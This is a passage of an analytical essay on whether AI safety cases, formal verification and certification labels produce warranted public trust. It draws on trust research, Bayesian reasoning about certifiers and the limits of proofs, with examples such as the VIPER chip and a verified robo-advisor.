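# Do formal safety arguments produce warranted public trust in AI systems?

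## Formal safety arguments and the case for telling the public about them

A formal safety argument sets out in writing the reasoning for concluding that a technical system is safe enough to use. Its most developed form is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some governments, have begun to adapt the method to AI. The immediate readers are specialists such as regulators, auditors and company boards, but advocates often promise that the public will also trust AI more, and with better reason, once developers can show such arguments. Engineers can help assess that promise by working out how closely these arguments match a system's real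 safety, and psychologists can help by studying how people respond to arguments they cannot check.

### The parts of a safety case

The definition of a safety case that engineers cite most comes from a British military standard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes it from UK Defence Standard 00-56, under which the argument must show that the system is "acceptably safe for a specific application" in a particular operating environment. The word "acceptably" implies that some risk remains. The conclusion applies only to that application and environment, so a safety case for a chatbot that answers staff questions inside one hospital would not carry over to the same model released as a free app.

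Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, describe a safety case as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use slightly different components: objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, whose argument must convince reviewers who start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Good test results are therefore not a safety case unless someone also explains why they are enough.

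A developer might claim that its chatbot does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It would first have to define "materially", and Buhl and colleagues sketch one way to do so. The developer could call the risk unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. It could then make what researchers call an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to do serious harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, and the steps transfer easily to the weapon example. The developer lists the ways harm could come about, each with an actor, a method and a target. It argues that only the easiest of these need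 testing, since a model that cannot help with an easy route very likely cannot help with a hard one. It picks a harmless task to stand in for each dangerous one, such as a routine laboratory procedure in place of growing a pathogen, and measures how much the model helps people with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Among 153 novices, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. This is the right kind of evidence, but how far it supports the claim depends on the argument around it. The developer has to argue that the laboratory tasks resemble the dangerous ones, that a newer model would help no more than those of mid-2025, and that 153 people are enough to detect an effect that matters. No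 trial of this size could support a figure of one in ten million by itself. If one developer argued each of these steps and another cited the same trial without doing so, somebody who read only the headline claim could not tell them apart.

### From reactors to language models

Safety cases spread through British industry after disasters. According to Habli and colleagues, the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. In a safety case, the company argues that it has met a goal set by the regulator, since the company knows its own machinery best. In each industry, this replaced an approach in which the regulator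 wrote detailed rules and checked that companies followed them. Aviation, defence and the makers of self-driving cars also use safety cases, though Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it on face validity rather than on conclusive evidence that it works.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace how safety cases reached frontier AI. Two early papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, borrowed the idea from older industries and cited its record there as their reason. Two international reviews of AI safety research then took their definitions from those papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their safety policies, and AISI began a research programme on them in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to an earlier stage,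 training. The company wants structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can easily make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers build up a conventional safety case from the first design to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing alarming. They compare this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of choices engineers made while designing it, with testing as one step among many. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by noting that nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line to a specification, so its developers discover its capabilities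 after training. The consequence, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a piece for AISI, is that researchers do not yet know how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

### What a lay person gets to see

The AISI researchers can imagine developers publishing safety cases much as they now publish model cards, the summary documents that accompany a release. Developers have not yet done this on any scale. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, frontier developers do not make safety cases for their models available even to customers who could use them in their own safety arguments. Publication would also help lay people less than it might seem, because they lack the training to check the technical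 argument themselves, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues warn that safety cases may be long and technical.

Lay people, then, usually receive a piece of the argument or someone's verdict on it, such as a proof, a probability, a certificate or an expert's endorsement. Suppose a town has bought a driverless shuttle bus and wants its residents to ride it.

The town could cite a formal verification of its bus, which is a mathematical proof, usually done with a computer, that a system or a model of it meets a written specification. The specification might require, for instance, that the bus never move while its doors are open. The result is certain if the proof's assumptions hold, but it covers only what the specification states. A proof about the doors would not show a worried resident whether the bus is safe for pedestrians.

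A probability, such as at most one serious injury in so many million kilometres, would address that worry more directly. It also comes in degrees, so a resident could in principle give more credit to a better figure. But she cannot see how the town's engineers arrived at the figure or how much they had to assume.

A third party issues a certificate to vouch that it has checked the system against set criteria. The certificate reduces a long inquiry to pass or fail. A bus that barely passed inspection carries the same sticker as one that passed easily, and few passengers will ever look up the criteria.

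The town could instead ask a professor of vehicle safety to endorse the bus. With no argument to assess, the resident would have to judge whether the professor is competent and honest, and whether the manufacturer pays the professor.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues list formal proofs and expert judgements as possible evidence in a safety case, express the case's objective as a probability, and describe review by an independent third party. Outside the safety case, the public sees each of these four without the reasoning that determines how much weight it deserves.

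### The promise of public trust

The University of York, a centre of safety-case research, has stated the optimistic view most directly. Its *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK*, published ahead of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, advised policymakers to "use AI safety cases to build public trust". It said that by stipulating the need for them, policymakers could "foster greater public acceptance and trustworthiness of AI". But a policy could make the public more accepting of AI without making AI more trustworthy, or the reverse. Writing for Lloyd's Register Foundation, its partner and funder, the same York programme called systematic methods of assurance "essential" for giving the public assurances they can believe. It cited a poll in which 65% of respondents worldwide said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver.

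Other advocates link safety arguments to trust more briefly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues list three purposes that safety cases could serve for a developer, one of which is building trust with users, governments and the firms that build on a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gives "build trust" as a reason for consulting experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic (2026) makes the more modest request that developers publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, so that governments, evaluators and the public have a record of how a company manages risk. Such a record is useful even to people who end up trusting the company less.

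Worries about public trust in AI help explain the appeal of telling people about formal safety arguments. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two-thirds of them used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and people had become less trusting since a 17-country study that predated ChatGPT. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that AI will not spread through the economy and society if people do not trust it. Whether 46% is too low depends on how much trust the systems deserve, and some may deserve less.

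### Three premises

So the goal has to be warranted trust, meaning trust that people have in a system because it is trustworthy, and that would change if its trustworthiness did. An optimist who claims that publishing formal arguments produces this kind of trust needs three premises.

Premise 1: The formal argument really indicates that the system is reliable.

Premise 2: Hearing of the argument changes how far lay people trust the system.

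Premise 3: The change depends on how good the argument is, so that a weak argument earns less trust than a strong one.

Conclusion: The resulting trust is warranted.

Premise 3 is needed because a sound argument can raise trust without making that trust warranted. Suppose two companies each release a chatbot and announce that a safety case shows it to be of no material help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. The first company ran a careful laboratory trial and argued every step from the trial to the claim. The second gave its model only a multiple-choice quiz, and its chatbot is dangerous. After the announcements, the share of people who trust each chatbot rises from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100. Premises 1 and 2 both hold for the first company, since its argument is sound and hearing of it raised trust. But the 20 people it persuaded would have been persuaded just as readily by a quiz, so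 they are right about its chatbot by luck.

The first company's new users would have trusted their chatbot just as much if it had been dangerous and the safety case for it correspondingly thin. Someone could reply that the second company fails premise 1, so the fault lies with its bad argument and not with the public. That is a fair description of the second company, but it doesn't show that the trust of the first company's new users is warranted.

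Premise 3 does not require members of the public to judge arguments for themselves, because a regulator could reject weak safety cases before they were announced. The second announcement would then never appear, and people who believed every announcement they read would still end up trusting the right chatbot. This works only if the regulator can check enough of what a lab claims. Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that a lab may publish a safety case and invite auditors in, but no outsider can confirm that the auditors examined the system that people actually use. The Commons committee counts the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the British framework.

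Researchers need different experiments to test premises 2 and 3. If formal arguments raise trust, as the optimist expects, people who hear of a strong argument will on average have more trust than people who hear of none. If premise 3 is true, they will also have more trust than people who hear of a weak argument. A thoroughly gullible public would pass the first test but fail the second, because hearing of either argument would raise its trust by the same amount.

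Most studies only compare people who hear of a safety argument with people who hear of none. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), for example, participants decided how much money to entrust to an automated investment adviser. Some learned nothing more about it, some learned that a reliable agency had certified it, and some learned that a formal proof showed it would take their investment preferences into account. Trust hardly differed between the groups, which counts against premise 2, at least for this product. The experiment could not have supported premise 3, because no group read about a careless certifier or an irrelevant proof.

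## What makes trust warranted

To find out whether lay people would trust a system less if the safety argument for it were weak, a researcher has to measure their trust. This is hard, partly because people use "trust" to mean several things that can change independently.

How reliably the town's driverless bus stops for pedestrians does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. The bus's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets a passenger's needs. The passenger cannot observe this directly, so she estimates it, and psychologists call her estimate perceived trustworthiness. She trusts the bus if she thinks well enough of it to be willing to stake her safety on it, and she relies on it when she gets on.

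An AI system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on who is using it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both want at least 90% accuracy, the system is trustworthy only for the one with light skin.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. This is still the most common definition in work on AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. An operator may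 trust an automatic controller completely and still run the plant by hand because switching the controller on takes more effort than it saves.

### Trust in a contract

Someone may trust the bus to keep its doors shut while moving but doubt that it will detect a child behind a parked car. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in AI is always trust that a system will keep to a contract, meaning some behaviour that the user expects of it in a given context, whether or not anyone has written it down.

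Trustworthiness: A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.

A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Trust also requires that she perceive some risk.

A person's trust in an AI system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if changing the system's ability to keep its contract could, at least in theory, change the person's trust.

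If a passenger would have been just as confident in a bus with poorer cameras, her trust is unwarranted, even if her own bus is excellent. Distrust can be warranted in the same way. Jacovi and colleagues want people to distrust a system that cannot keep a contract, because they can then still use it for what it does well.

A contract can cover something narrower than overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If it scores loan applicants, and an explanation shows that it is usually right about one group, a loan officer can trust its scores for that group and ignore the rest.

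In a formal verification, the specification serves as the contract. If a resident hears about the proof for the bus's doors and becomes more willing to step out in front of the bus, she is trusting it to keep a contract that nobody has proved it will keep.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways for trust to become warranted. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the system reasons and finds that it reasons as she thinks it should. This is mostly out of reach for lay people, who often don't know what good reasoning in a specialist field looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It amounts to trust in whatever test the system has passed, so it is warranted only if passing the test requires being able to keep the contract.

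### Calibrated and well-placed trust

Researchers on automation had long used a simpler standard, that trust should match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted its navigation system. When it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust led some paper mill operators to reject automated controllers that could have helped them.

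Lee and See separate calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. If resolution is poor, a large change in what a system can do produces only a small change in trust. Premise 3 requires something close to resolution. But researchers do not use any of these terms consistently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and some writers say "calibrated" where Jacovi and colleagues say "warranted". The distinction between those two terms matters because a person's trust can match what a system can do for the wrong reason.

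The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a related point about public life for more than twenty years. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she told an audience at the British parliament that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him a great deal, and he defrauded them. O'Neill recommends trusting the trustworthy and refusing trust to everyone else. By this standard, the advice to "use AI safety cases to build public trust" leaves out half of the task, which is helping people refuse trust to those who don't deserve it.

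O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, applies the idea to audits, which resemble safety cases in that experts write them and the public is supposed to benefit. She argues that an audit is worth having only if it reveals who is trustworthy and who isn't. Institutions spent two or three decades becoming more accountable, she observes, while polls reported falling trust in them. She attributes this partly to reports that gave non-experts nothing they could assess. The polls are weak evidence for her explanation, and O'Neill doubts that they measure trust well. The explanation is still plausible, and publishing several hundred pages of safety argument could create the same problem.

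People can be more discriminating about when to trust automation without trusting it less overall. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation, and so were more comfortable with it, noticed 53% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers noticed 19%.

O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." For a formally verified system, this is true at most for someone who can check the proof, and only for the contract in the specification. A lay passenger still has to trust whoever tells her that the proof exists and that it covers what she cares about.

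### How evidence reaches a lay person

Trust can change with a system only if evidence of the system's changes can reach the people who trust it. Schlicker and colleagues describe how this happens in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which they adapted from psychological work on how people judge each other's personalities. People can't directly see how extraverted a stranger is, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Similarly, they infer how trustworthy a system is from trust cues, and the inference is accurate only if four conditions hold.

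The bus's record of near misses helps a passenger judge its safety only if four conditions hold. The record has to be relevant, which means that more dangerous buses have worse records. It has to be available, and it isn't if the operator keeps it confidential. The passenger has to detect it, which is unlikely if the town puts it behind a faint link at the bottom of a web page. She also has to use it correctly, by interpreting it properly and giving it the right weight, which lay people often fail to do. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system influence lay people more than large-scale test results, so two smooth rides might count for more than a million kilometres of trials.

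People also use cues that have little or nothing to do with the system's quality. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which applies the model to university chatbots, mentions interface design as a cue that can strongly affect how trustworthy a system seems.

Most formal arguments reach the public as what Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of the system. A certification label is the standard example. Secondary cues save people a lot of work, but they depend on the assessor's standards. A certifier might check how the bus handles personal data and award it a "trustworthy AI" label, which passengers then take to mean that its brakes are safe. Some secondary cues are fraudulent, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

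The model also helps assign blame. If the operator hides the record of near misses, a passenger who weighs everything else sensibly may still think far too highly of the bus. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate. The remedy is to publish the record, since teaching her to reason better would not help.

### Logos, inspectors and luck

These definitions lead to different conclusions in some awkward cases. Suppose first that Ruth trusts a safe bus because she recognises the manufacturer's logo. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. A well-funded developer can afford both a good interface and a good model, so models with good interfaces tend to be good. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust the model as much as before. The user's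 trust is therefore unwarranted, and so is Ruth's.

If famous manufacturers do make safer buses on average, the logo is good evidence, and Ruth is right to think better of this bus. It may then seem harsh to call her trust unwarranted, but I think the evidence makes her reasonable without making her trust warranted.

Her trust would still not fall if this manufacturer built a dangerous bus for once. Her trust would become warranted if the manufacturer refused to put its logo on bad buses, because the logo would then depend on the quality of the bus.

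Omar knows nothing about brakes or software, and trusts the bus because a competent inspector passed it. If the bus had been dangerous, the inspector would have failed it and Omar would have stayed off. His trust is warranted even though he could not give a technical reason for it. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this case, which they call trust by proxy.

However, Omar might have believed an incompetent inspector just as readily. Jacovi and colleagues treat the question of which experts deserve trust as one about trust between people, which their definition of warrant does not cover. A government that wants to use safety cases still has to address that question. Omar's trust depends on the bus's actual safety only as long as somebody keeps incompetent inspectors out of the job or he learns to recognize them. How well lay people choose which experts to defer to has to be tested experimentally.

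Suppose Leo is 80% confident in every machine he meets, and he boards a bus that happens to deserve exactly that much confidence. His trust in the bus is calibrated but unwarranted. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* offers a way to describe what is missing. It treats trusting as a performance with an aim, following Ernest Sosa's work on belief, in which an archer's shot is "apt" if it hits the target because of her skill and not because of a lucky gust of wind. Leo's level of trust is right for this bus, but not because of any skill in judging machines.

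Karl has the reverse problem. Shown five buses that deserve 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% trust, he rates each one ten points too high, but his trust rises and falls as it should. A researcher who tested both men on only the 80% bus would find Leo's trust accurate and Karl's too high. If she tested them on all five, she would find that only Karl's trust varies with how much the bus deserves, and that he could correct his error by subtracting ten points.

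### What a label justifies

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out how much confidence a certification label deserves. For a label it reads:

P(reliable | label) = P(label | reliable) × P(reliable) / P(label)

The left side is the probability that a labeled system is reliable. Imagine 1,000 systems, half of them reliable. A lax certifier labels 90% of the reliable systems and 60% of the unreliable ones, or 450 and 300 systems respectively. Of the 750 labeled systems, 60% are reliable. Someone who was 50% confident that a system was reliable should therefore become only 60% confident on seeing the label.

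A strict certifier also passes 90% of the reliable systems but only 5% of the unreliable ones. It labels 450 reliable systems and 25 unreliable ones, so about 95% of the systems with its label are reliable. The two certifiers differ only in how many unreliable systems they pass, which a label does not normally show.

Suppose that people become 85% confident in a system whichever label they see. They then overtrust systems with the lax label by 25 points and undertrust those with the strict label by about ten. The maker of a doubtful product would benefit from choosing the lax certifier, since its label is easier to get and people trust it just as much.

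People may be unable to tell the labels apart. If each certifier examined 1,000 such systems, 1,225 systems would be labelled in all, and 900 of them, or about 73%, would be reliable. A careful person who saw a label without knowing who issued it should then be about 73% confident that the system is reliable. That is the best estimate she can make with what she knows, but it is wrong for both certifiers. To do better, she would need to know who issued the label and how often that certifier passes bad systems.

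How much confidence is warranted also depends on what proportion of all systems are reliable. If 90% were reliable, even the lax label would justify 93% confidence, and the people who stopped at 85% would be too cautious. A researcher who does not know this proportion cannot tell whether 85% is too high or too low, but she can still say that the strict label justifies more confidence than the lax one, because that is true for any proportion other than 0% or 100%. This makes it easier to test whether trust is sensitive to the strength of an argument than whether it is calibrated.

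### An experiment that could detect warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that follows from their definition. The researcher measures trust, changes the system's trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust is warranted. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, suggest a similar test for a single trust cue, in which the researcher varies the quality the cue is supposed to reflect and checks whether trust changes with it.

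The test needs some adjustment for formal arguments. If a researcher secretly made the bus worse but showed people the same certificate, their trust could not change, because they would have no way to detect the difference. The researcher also has to vary the quality of the argument and give participants at least some chance of noticing. The table compares the confidence that the two labels justify with the confidence of three hypothetical publics.

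| | No label | Lax label | Strict label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified by Bayes' rule | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Gullible public | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Unmoved public | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Discerning but wary public | 40% | 50% | 80% |

Compared with no label, the strict label adds 35 points in the gullible public and 40 in the wary one, so a study without the lax label could hardly distinguish the two publics. The lax label adds 35 points in the gullible public but only 10 in the wary one.

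The full design therefore has at least three versions of the argument (none, weak and strong) and two versions of the system (reliable and unreliable), with participants randomly assigned to the six combinations. The weak and strong arguments should have the same length, tone and layout, so that polish can't explain a difference in trust between them. They could differ in how many bad systems the certifier lets through, or in whether a proof concerns pedestrians or only doors. Participants would rate their trust after reading, then use the system, see it succeed or fail, and rate their trust again. Combining a strong argument with an unreliable system would show whether the argument makes people slower to respond to failures.

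Some participants should also get a plain statement of how strong the argument is. If only this group responds to the argument's strength, people can use the information but the ordinary presentation obscures it. If neither group responds, better presentation is unlikely to be enough. It would also help to have each participant judge several systems, since Lee and See report that some people's trust changes a great deal with a machine's capability while other people's hardly changes, and an average across participants would hide that difference.

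Finally, trust requires that a person risk something by relying on the model. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust, because nothing bad happens to them if the model is wrong.

### When answers and actions disagree

Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or by watching what people do, and the results may differ. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

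Behaviour depends on the stakes as well as on trust. Schlicker and colleagues describe two thresholds. A person whose opinion of a system passes the first is willing, in general, to be vulnerable to it. She acts on that willingness only if her opinion also passes the second, which rises with the possible losses and falls with the possible gains. An argument might improve a resident's opinion of the bus enough for her to say she trusts it, but not enough for her to put her child on it. Time pressure and social conformity can also make people rely on a system they don't particularly trust.

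Whether people's actions show trust also depends on whether they have a choice. O'Neill points out that people who tell pollsters they distrust the water companies mostly go on drinking tap water, although they could boil it or buy bottled water. She concludes that expressing mistrust takes little effort. But she accepts that people's actions are poor evidence of trust or mistrust when they have no alternative. For example, a resident's use of a driverless bus shows very little about whether they trust it if they ride it because the town has cancelled the old bus.

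The questionnaires also have faults. The one AI researchers use most often dates from 2000 and has twelve items, which its designers meant to combine into a single score from distrust to trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. A single score fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. On the combined scale, a label that reduced people's distrust without increasing their trust could therefore look like one that made them trust the system. Schlicker and colleagues add that one item measures familiarity with the system, although people can trust a system they have never used.

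It is safest to measure both what participants say and what they do, and to give them a real alternative, such as keeping their money or doing the task themselves. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* measured both stated trust and investment. If a strong argument changes what people do with their money but not what they say, the researcher should check whether the questionnaire was too insensitive to detect a change before concluding that the argument had no effect on their trust.

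## How far a formal argument shows that a system is safe

Premise 1 was that a formal argument indicates that a system is reliable. The premise looks strongest for mathematical proofs, but a proof about an AI system usually establishes a much narrower claim than "this system is safe".

### A proof about a robo-advisor

A robo-advisor is a program that picks investments for a client on the basis of a questionnaire. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, whose participants trusted a verified advisor hardly more than an unverified one, describe how engineers could prove that it gives cautious clients low-risk portfolios. The engineers start by writing the property as a formula:

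∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

Here x is one client's complete set of answers, f(x) is the portfolio the advisor recommends to that client, and ∀x means "for every possible x". The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires a low-risk portfolio for every risk-averse client and allows a high-risk one for clients who seek risk.

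The engineers then have to define these terms exactly. RiskAverse(x) might mean that the client chose 1 or 2 on a five-point question about tolerating losses, and LowRisk might mean that at most 20% of the portfolio is in shares.

Engineers also have to translate the advisor itself into logic. A neural network consists of many small units, each of which typically multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers can write each of these steps as an equation, so the whole network becomes one very long formula.

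A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, which here would be a set of answers from a risk-averse client for whom the advisor picks a portfolio that isn't low-risk. If the solver finds one, the engineers know which client the advisor would fail and can correct the advisor. If the solver establishes that there is no counterexample, it has proved the property. With a large network, the solver may run out of time, and the engineers still won't know whether the property holds.

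The proof covers every possible client, including those with combinations of answers that nobody would think of testing. Testing cannot do this, because twelve questions with ten possible answers each allow a trillion combinations, and a firm that tested its advisor on a million of them would have tried one in a million.

Tausch and colleagues conclude that verification offers "an absolute level of reliability" and that engineers can safely use a verified system in the real world. The claim about reliability is fair if it refers only to the property in the formula. It doesn't follow that the system is safe to use, because a client can lose her savings in ways that the formula does not rule out.

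### What the formula leaves out

Tausch and colleagues state the property both in words and as a formula, and the formula is weaker. The verbal version allows riskier portfolios only for clients who explicitly say they are comfortable with risk. The formula places no restriction on the portfolios of clients who neither avoid nor seek risk, so an advisor that put all of them into the most speculative shares on the market would still satisfy it.

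This mistake is easy to correct. The engineers could require a low-risk portfolio for everyone who is not risk-seeking:

∀x: ¬RiskSeeking(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

where ¬ means "not". Other gaps are harder to close. If "low-risk" means at most 20% in shares, the advisor could put a pensioner's entire savings into the bonds of one failing bank. The engineers could add a rule about spreading investments, then one about fees, and so on, but the solver cannot alert them to a danger that they forgot to write down.

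The formula also describes only the network, which is one part of the app the client uses. If the app mixes up two answers before passing them on, or the firm retrains the network next month, the proof no longer applies to what she is using. She may also have misunderstood the question about losses, in which case the advisor gives her the wrong portfolio even though it satisfies the formula.

Pure mathematicians have much less trouble of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, is an 1859 conjecture that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one particular line, apart from a known series of exceptions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that was found with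 the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. A mathematician who trusts the checker needs to read only the few lines that state the theorem, and mathematicians agree on what those lines should be.

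In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out that even machine-checked mathematical proofs are highly sensitive to how their authors formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert.

There is no agreed formal statement of "this assistant is safe" for an expert to check. For example, if a chatbot tells people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, its answer protects a parent and helps a poisoner, and both may ask in the same words. A formula that covers only the chatbot's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the person does next. The developer would have to extend the formula to cover people's intentions and actions, or settle for proving something other than safety.

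### The "mathematically perfect" chip

Engineers and journalists were already arguing about the limits of proof in the 1980s, over a microprocessor called VIPER. A research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. Ordinary chips were too complicated to test exhaustively, so VIPER's designers set out to prove their design correct. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip".

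Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, carried out the formal proofs under a contract with the designers. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* she explains how far she got. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, and the plan was to prove that each level agreed with the one above.

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn reported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and main registers | The standard for the other levels |
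| Major state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Proved to agree with the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect | Behaviour derived, agreement with the top level not yet proved |
| Gate-level design | The circuit's logic gates | Checked by a form of simulation, with no formal proof |
| The chip | The manufactured object | Not something that anyone can prove correct |

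The completed proof, in the second row, did not show that VIPER could add. Both levels used the same symbol for the chip's arithmetic unit, and the proof never required anyone to work out what that symbol stood for.

Promotional material for the VIPER chip offered customers "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and one brochure extended the claim to the gate-level design. Cohn objected that, to her knowledge, nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level. She thought that whether the brochure was false depended on what its author meant by "proven". Cohn and VIPER's designers used "verification" to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic, but a salesman could have been thinking of the simulation. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The controversy reached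 Parliament that year, when an MP asked how far the ministry's announcements about VIPER's reliability had helped to launch it on the market. The minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, 1991).

Cohn argues more generally that a proof connects two descriptions. One is supposed to match what the designers want and the other is supposed to match the device, but nobody can prove either match. She found small errors in the designers' top-level specification and in their major state model. She also made one herself when she swapped the names of two lines while translating a diagram into logic. She derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version and later found the mistake only through an unsystematic inspection.

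Cohn's proofs also rested on assumptions, for instance that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction. Such assumptions appear in the formal theorem, but Cohn warned that advertisements easily omit them. A lay person who has only seen the advertisement cannot know that they exist.

The VIPER affair is better evidence that sellers overstate proofs than that proofs are useless. The errors in the models did not show up in the manufactured chips. Cohn thought such proofs contributed little to the reliability of real systems, but she offered this as a guess outside her field. Engineers have since closed some of the gaps between levels. For example, CompCert, a verified compiler, guarantees that safety properties proved of a program's source code also hold for the code the machine runs (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025, *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*).

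### Proofs that depend on an unproved assumption

Cryptographers also use proofs to argue that systems are safe, and they have learned from experience how such arguments fail. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, review fifteen years of their own criticism of these proofs. A security proof needs an exact description of the system, a definition of the attacker's abilities and goals, and some assumptions. It then shows that if an attacker succeeds, one of the assumptions must be false.

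A security proof may not apply to a real system if it describes that system slightly wrongly, as happened with Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by sending each other points on a curve, each of which has two coordinates. Each device then calculates and displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match, which is supposed to reveal any intruder who has tampered with the points. In 2009 the cryptographer Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure, but in his version the devices calculated the number from both coordinates, while real devices used only the first.

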